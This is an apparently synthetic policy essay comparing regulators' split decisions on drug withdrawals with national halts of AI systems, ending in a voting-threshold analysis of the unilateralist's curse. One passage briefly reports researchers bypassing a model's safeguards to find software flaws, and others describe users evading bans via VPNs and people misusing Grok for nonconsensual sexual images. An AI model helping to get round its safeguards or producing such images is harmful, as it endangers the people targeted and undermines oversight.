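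There is more direct evidence that the press affects how quickly the FDA acts. *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) measured how long two divisions of the FDA's drug centre took to issue warning letters. The divisions acted faster after critical coverage and more slowly after favourable coverage, but only when the press was paying close attention. Almost all the criticism was that the FDA did too little. A warning letter is much less drastic than a withdrawal, but the finding fits the FDA's decision to call a hearing on troglitazone after a newspaper series about the deaths.

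Rimkutė used the same theory to explain the split over bisphenol A. In France, campaigners, consumers and ministers all wanted strict rules, so ANSES stressed its role in protecting the public. EFSA faced conflicting demands from member states, industry and campaigners, and defended itself by stressing scientific rigour. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two agencies and one chemical. Even if ANSES responded to public pressure, it wasn't necessarily wrong. In 2023 EFSA reassessed the chemical and concluded that it was a health concern after all.

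The theory's main weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. It can explain a withdrawal as fear of looking careless, and a decision to keep the drug as fear of admitting a mistake. It can be tested only if someone identifies the audience and the threat before the agency decides. Explanations based on regulatory culture have a related problem. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* attributed the FDA's leniency after 1992 to a pro-industry culture. That explanation fits troglitazone but not the FDA's suspension of Ixchiq in 2025.

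### Scoring the cases

The table scores each explanation for each case. A 2 means documents or the course of events directly support the explanation, a 1 means it is plausible but unconfirmed, and a 0 means it has little support in the record. The scores are judgements, and another reader of the same records might differ by a point on some of them.

| Case | Reading of data | Benefit and alternatives | Tolerance for error | Legal powers and burdens | Company conduct | Reputation and politics |
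|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamizole, since 1974 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triazolam, 1991–93 (UK, US) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Troglitazone, 1997 (UK, US) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Troglitazone, 1999 (UK, US) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rosiglitazone, 2010 (EU, US) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pioglitazone, 2011 (France, EMA) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diane-35, 2013 (France, EMA) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
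| AstraZeneca vaccine, 2021 (Denmark, UK) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ixchiq, 2025 (US, EU) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ixchiq, 2026 (UK, EU) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avacopan, 2026 (US, EU) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Benefit and alternatives have the most support, with a 2 in six of the 11 rows. Reputation and politics score 1 in seven rows but never 2. The table favours explanations that officials put in writing. They record how they read a trial but don't write that they are protecting their agency's name, so the reputation and politics column could hardly score higher.

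The EMA may have seen less benefit in rosiglitazone than the FDA did, or it may have demanded more proof of the same benefit. Both explanations fit the case equally well. The votes of the FDA's advisers give a hint. Twenty-one had significant heart concerns about the drug compared with pioglitazone, but only 12 voted for removal, so at least nine who had that concern still wanted to keep the drug. To learn why, the FDA would have had to ask each adviser for separate estimates of the risk, its size and the loss to patients before asking for a decision. The reanalysis of RECORD could have been another test, because an agency worried mainly about the risk should have relented when the risk looked smaller. The FDA did relent, but the EMA never had to decide because the company let the authorisation lapse.

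With pioglitazone, French officials may have believed patients didn't need the drug, or they may have wanted to avoid another scandal like Mediator. Comparing their decisions on similar drugs before and after that scandal would help. If the French agency had been just as strict beforehand, the scandal would explain little. If it became stricter when the scandal broke and relaxed as memories of it faded, reputation would deserve a score of 2.

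Ixchiq is the hardest recent split to explain. When the FDA reversed itself in August 2025, the new director of its biologics centre may have believed the vaccine was more dangerous than the agency had previously thought, or may have been less willing to accept the same danger. A full account of how the FDA's analysts arrived at their assumed rates of harm would show whether those rates had a scientific basis. It would also help to know whether the centre made the same allowance for unreported cases when it assessed other vaccines.

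The effect of legal powers is easier to test, because American law lets the FDA halt a vaccine faster than a pill. If the law causes the splits between America and Europe, the FDA should lag behind the EMA on pills but not on vaccines. Ixchiq and avacopan fit that pattern, but a proper test would need every vaccine and pill withdrawal, with the date each agency received the evidence.

To find out whether the risk from metamizole really varies between countries, researchers would have to measure the blood disorder the same way in countries that sell the drug and, using older records, in countries that no longer sell it.

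## National halts of AI systems and what the drug cases say about them

Several governments have stopped companies from offering an AI system in their country, while other governments that knew much the same facts left it available. These halts resemble the splits over drugs, but no regulator based one on a count of injuries. Most of the halts ended within weeks, after the company changed its product or promised to. One halt cut off users worldwide.

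### Four halts and how they ended

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, a chatbot released four months earlier. DataGuidance's *Italy* reports that the order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That article lets an authority limit or ban the use of personal data. The Garante found breaches of five other articles, including those on the legal basis for using the data, on what a company must tell people, and on children. In response, OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law.

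The GDPR applies in every EU country and ChatGPT worked the same way in all of them, so this was close to a true split. Austria, France and Spain left the service available. Their authorities may have shared the Garante's doubts about OpenAI and disagreed only about the urgency. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April: be more open about how it used data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training its system on users' data. After OpenAI responded, the Garante lifted the order in late April.

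The Garante's next big case, in January 2025, involved the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. When it questioned them, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Their app had gone from Italian app stores, but the website still worked, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered a limitation on the companies' data processing. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* notes that this limitation was definitive, whereas OpenAI's had been temporary. As with troglitazone and avacopan, the outcome depended heavily on whether the company cooperated.

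In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it, on 10 and 11 January (Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026)). Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the aim was to protect women, children and the public from fake pornography (Nusca 2026). The Philippines also blocked Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January after Grok's parent company agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026)).

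Indonesia followed by restoring access to Grok around 1 February, after the company committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. According to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), the ministry could suspend Grok again. The EU had seen the same images but opened an investigation instead of suspending Grok.

The American halt of June 2026 had much wider effects. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this outcome "a fragile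 truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Governments also take narrower steps. In October 2026, Sweden's government blocked ChatGPT and Claude, but apparently only on government computers (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why*, 2026).

### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

The Italian ban was sudden and confined to one country, so economists could treat it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program. Over the next three working days, there was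 no significant difference.

The 50% figure is fragile. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on any given day. Without a ban, the roughly 960 Italians who listed an organisation would therefore have published about 46 releases over the two days, counting at most one per person per day, so a 50% drop means about 23 missing releases. Three other measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did the output of Italians who listed no organisation.

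The same economists replaced this draft a year later with a larger study that reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs.

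A plausible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Later systems are far better at writing code, so a ban today could well have the opposite effect on beginners.

*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban and estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. Researchers have now reported a halving of one kind of output, a gain for beginners and a modest overall loss from the same four-week ban. Whichever estimate is right, programmers probably lost little by switching, because they could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard. Regulators can't conclude from this that halting an AI system does little harm when no substitute exists.

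The evidence that people got round the ban is more consistent. The simplest way was to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the ban raised VPN searches in Italy by 52 percentage points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week, on a scale that Google adjusts for each country's total searches. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymising network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. *Beyond Code* also shows VPN searches rising during the ban and returning to normal afterwards. Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, but the Tor figures suggest that at least some people did more than search.

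The productivity estimates are also less reliable because some of the supposedly banned programmers were still using ChatGPT. The blocks on Grok were even easier to evade. Indonesia and Malaysia had internet providers block the service through the domain name system, the internet's address book, and people could get around this by changing a setting or using a VPN (eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*).

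### European and American powers

The EU has since passed a law specifically on AI, the AI Act of 2024. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds an AI system risky and in breach of the Act can order the company to correct or withdraw it. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own territory, and must tell the European Commission and the other member states. Article 80 covers systems that a company has wrongly classed as low-risk.

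Under the Act as originally adopted, the other countries and the Commission normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act against the system too. If somebody does, under Article 81 the Commission consults both sides and decides, within six months of the original notice, whether the measure was justified. Every member state then restricts the system if it was, and otherwise the first country lifts its ban.

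This resembles the EU's referral procedure for medicines, but France's suspension of Diane-35 led to a joint review automatically, whereas under the AI Act a national ban is reviewed only if there is an objection. A small country without the staff to examine the system may not object, which after three months helps extend the ban to the whole Union.

Article 93 gives the Commission its own powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a decision would apply throughout the EU, much as the suspension of rosiglitazone did. But national privacy authorities keep their powers under the GDPR, so Italy could still act alone on the grounds it used in 2023.

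The United States has no comparable law, and in June 2026 the government relied on one written for another purpose. It never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world, including those in the United States, was unprecedented.

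American officials can halt an AI model far more easily than a pill. Avacopan was still on sale 46 weeks after the FDA first asked Amgen to withdraw it. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and shut the models down that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

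Under a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Drug law gives the government a similar power over an "imminent hazard", which it has used to remove only one drug, phenformin. If courts read "imminent" as broadly as the judge in that case did, the government could act on a danger some months off. On a narrower reading, it might have to wait until somebody was about to use the model in an attack.

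American states could also split among themselves. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Scribner (2026) pointed out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that states can already restrict who uses AI, where they use it and what it may do.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A country that withdraws a drug protects its own patients whatever its neighbours do, but a national halt of an AI system protects people to the same degree only if the harm comes from their own use of the system.

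Italy's orders came fairly close to this, because they were meant to stop companies from collecting the data of people in Italy. Indonesia's block was less complete. The block made it harder for Indonesians to create fake pornography with Grok, but it could not prevent people in other countries from making such images of Indonesian women. A national halt would do least against cyberattacks, since an attacker can use the model abroad to strike a hospital in the country that banned it.

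The decision model for drugs, which compares the expected harm (probability p times size H) with the loss from switching (B), can take this into account. If a national halt prevents only a share s of the harm, the condition becomes

p × s × H > B

Suppose H is 10 and B is 1. For a drug, s is close to 1, and the regulator should act once p exceeds 10%. For an AI system whose harm comes mostly from abroad, s might be 0.2, which raises the threshold to 50%. A country that thinks the danger is 30% likely should then leave the system running if it must act alone, even though it would gain from a halt that all countries joined. Ten countries could agree on everything, reason this way, and all leave a dangerous system in use.

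A halt can come too late once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. DeepSeek is open-source, so people can download a copy and run it themselves. The Garante's order applied to two companies and their handling of Italians' data, and it had no effect on copies running elsewhere. Pharmacies eventually run out of a withdrawn drug, but people can keep copying a published model. For such models, the important decision is whether to allow publication, which is closer to approving a drug than to withdrawing one.

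The developer's home country can cut off an AI system abroad as well as at home, which no drug regulator can do with a drug. Ixchiq stayed on sale in the EU, Canada and Brazil after Valneva gave up its American licence for the vaccine. But when the American government acted against Fable 5, Europeans lost access too, which left their regulators with nothing to decide. British officials had some evidence of their own, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before its release, but they could not have kept the model available even if they had thought the Americans were wrong.

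The European Commission objected mainly to the unequal treatment. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). European politicians from several parties concluded that Europe needed its own AI (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). China may create the same problem for its customers. In July it was reportedly considering a ban on foreign access to its best models (PYMNTS, *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models*, 2026).

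Home governments may also see the evidence first. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 called on companies to give the government 30 days' early access to new models, according to France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. Drug regulators in different countries usually receive much the same trial results from a company that wants to sell in all of them. If AI companies test with their own government first and that government keeps its findings secret, countries will often act differently because they have different evidence.

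The secrecy of the June order makes it hard to say whether the halt was justified. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models already available and found that they could identify the same flaws. If so, halting Fable 5 gave little protection, as did halting Rotarix once its rival was found to have a similar fault. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, as Warner-Lambert had in its low estimate of liver failures, and outsiders had no government account to compare it with.

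AI systems also differ from drugs in that companies can alter them quickly. Warner-Lambert could not make troglitazone less toxic to the liver. Within three weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and OpenAI took four weeks to change how it handled data. The speed of such changes makes a temporary halt more useful as a means of pressure and less harmful if it proves mistaken.

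Governments can settle a halt quickly but badly. Indonesia restored access to Grok based on a written commitment, and the drug cases give reasons to be wary of such commitments. With troglitazone, the FDA relied for two years on liver tests that few doctors ordered. A government that lifts a halt in return for new safeguards needs to test whether they work.

### Ten regulators, one system

The number of regulators affects the outcome even if all of them are competent and honest. Suppose ten national regulators examine the same AI system independently, and each has a 10% chance of halting it if it is safe and a 60% chance if it is dangerous.

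The chance that all ten leave a safe system alone is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a company with a safe system has a 65% chance of facing a mistaken halt somewhere. The chance that all ten halt a dangerous system is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so such a system will almost always stay available somewhere.

How much this matters depends on how far each decision reaches. If a halt protects only people inside the country, as with drugs, the errors stay local. On average, one country in ten loses a safe system and four in ten keep a dangerous one, which is no worse for them than if each regulator were the only one in the world. If a single halt can remove the system everywhere, the 65% becomes the chance that every country loses a safe system. If the harm crosses borders freely and only a halt by all ten regulators can prevent it, the 0.6% becomes the chance that the harm from a dangerous system is prevented.

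Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed both problems in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of N people can take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, but each judges the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. They call this the unilateralist's curse, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the group. For an action whose true value is one standard error below zero, p is 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

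The reverse problem arises when an action needs everyone's agreement and any one party can block it, as with a veto in the UN Security Council or a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A worldwide halt of a dangerous AI system would need every country to agree, so the least worried country would decide for all.

An unexpected halt by one of the ten would rarely fit the first form today. Italy could not close ChatGPT in France, and only the United States could stop Fable 5 worldwide. When only one country can stop a system worldwide, the curse does not arise, but the whole world depends on that country's judgement. The curse would arise if companies withdrew a system everywhere whenever any large market banned it, or if several countries each controlled something the system needed, such as its chips. The AI Act comes closer to creating the curse than most arrangements, because a ban by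 one member state extends to the others if none of them objects.

Requiring some intermediate number of regulators to agree does much better than requiring just one or all ten. The table uses the same ten regulators and error rates.

| Regulators who must favour a halt | Chance of halting a safe system | Chance of halting a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | 99.99% |
| 4 of 10 | 1.3% | 95% |
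| 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Requiring four votes instead of one prevents nearly all mistaken halts but misses about 5% of the dangerous systems. A simple majority is too high a threshold here, because each regulator is more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

The best rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If safe and dangerous systems are equally common, letting any one regulator halt a system for everyone beats the four-vote rule only when a missed danger does more than about 12 times the damage of a mistaken halt. If just one system in 100 is dangerous, it must do nearly 1,200 times the damage. A possible catastrophe might exceed even that, especially if the halt lasts only a few weeks, but an ordinary harm such as a privacy breach would not.

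### When the regulators are not independent

All these figures are calculated as if regulators made mistakes independently of one another, which they seldom do. Regulators often rely on the same tests, many of them run by the developer. They also copy one another. European governments appear to have done so when they paused AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did.

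Suppose that all ten regulators follow one assessment half the time and judge independently the other half. At least one then halts a safe system in 38% of cases instead of 65%, and all ten halt a dangerous one in 30% instead of 0.6%. Copying therefore reduces the problem at both extremes, but it makes the four-vote rule less reliable. Under that rule, the chance of halting a safe system rises from 1.3% to 5.6%, and the chance of halting a dangerous one falls from 95% to 77%. If all ten regulators read the same company's report, they provide little more protection than one regulator would.

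Bostrom and colleagues' model also assumes that everyone involved wants what is best for all, but a government might halt a foreign system, or leave a domestic one running, to help its own industry. Sharing evidence would not correct a halt made for political reasons. Just Security noted speculation that Washington had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk that February.

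### When countries should decide together

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. People can follow it by pooling their evidence, demanding stronger evidence than they would if nobody else could act, or accepting the decision of a vote or an institution. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate one standard error above zero. They warned that obeying national law is not enough when the effects are international, because it only moves the problem from individuals to nations.

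Pooling evidence is the least controversial of these methods, and the drug cases partly support it. Glaxo acted on troglitazone because of injuries in America and Japan. But the British and American regulators discussed the drug by video link and still disagreed in 1999, so countries that share evidence often need to make a joint decision as well. The case for joint decisions is strongest when harm crosses borders, because countries acting alone then have too little reason to halt a dangerous system.

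The first argument for letting countries differ is that harms and benefits vary between them. Denmark could drop AstraZeneca's vaccine because it had few Covid cases and was expecting other vaccines. A country whose citizens care more about privacy, or whose programmers have good substitutes, may reasonably ban a chatbot that its neighbour keeps. Neither country would be making a mistake, and a vote between them would only force one to accept a decision suited to the other's circumstances.

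Researchers can also learn from differences between countries' decisions. Economists could measure how a ChatGPT ban affected programmers only because Italy had one and its neighbours did not, just as France could study pholcodine by looking at Norway and Sweden. A country that acts early may also turn out to be right. Sales of phenformin had stopped in Norway and Canada before the American government treated the drug as an emergency, and a rule against acting alone would have discouraged such early action.

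Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged a broader version of this objection. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and it is unclear whether the principle of conformity would have improved history. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They replied that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from their concession about progress.

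The objection has some force for regulators, who can also be too deferential. Small drug agencies often wait for the FDA or the EMA, and a regulator that rarely acts first hardly needs a principle of restraint. The curse is also milder when an action can be undone. Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT after four weeks, with no obvious lasting damage, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. That favours letting one country immediately halt a system on its own territory, provided the halt is temporary and others soon examine the reasons for it. A country whose halt would affect the whole world should need stronger evidence, and should show it to the governments whose citizens lose access.

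Scientists have done something similar without a law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines and the work resumed. It was easier to maintain because the scientists belonged to one profession and none of them could gain a military lead by continuing.

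The EU's referral procedure for medicines is the closest to a formal version of such a review. A similar review for AI would have to be much quicker. The AI Act gives the Commission up to six months to settle a disputed national ban, but Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the blocks on Grok and the American order against Fable 5 each ended within five weeks.
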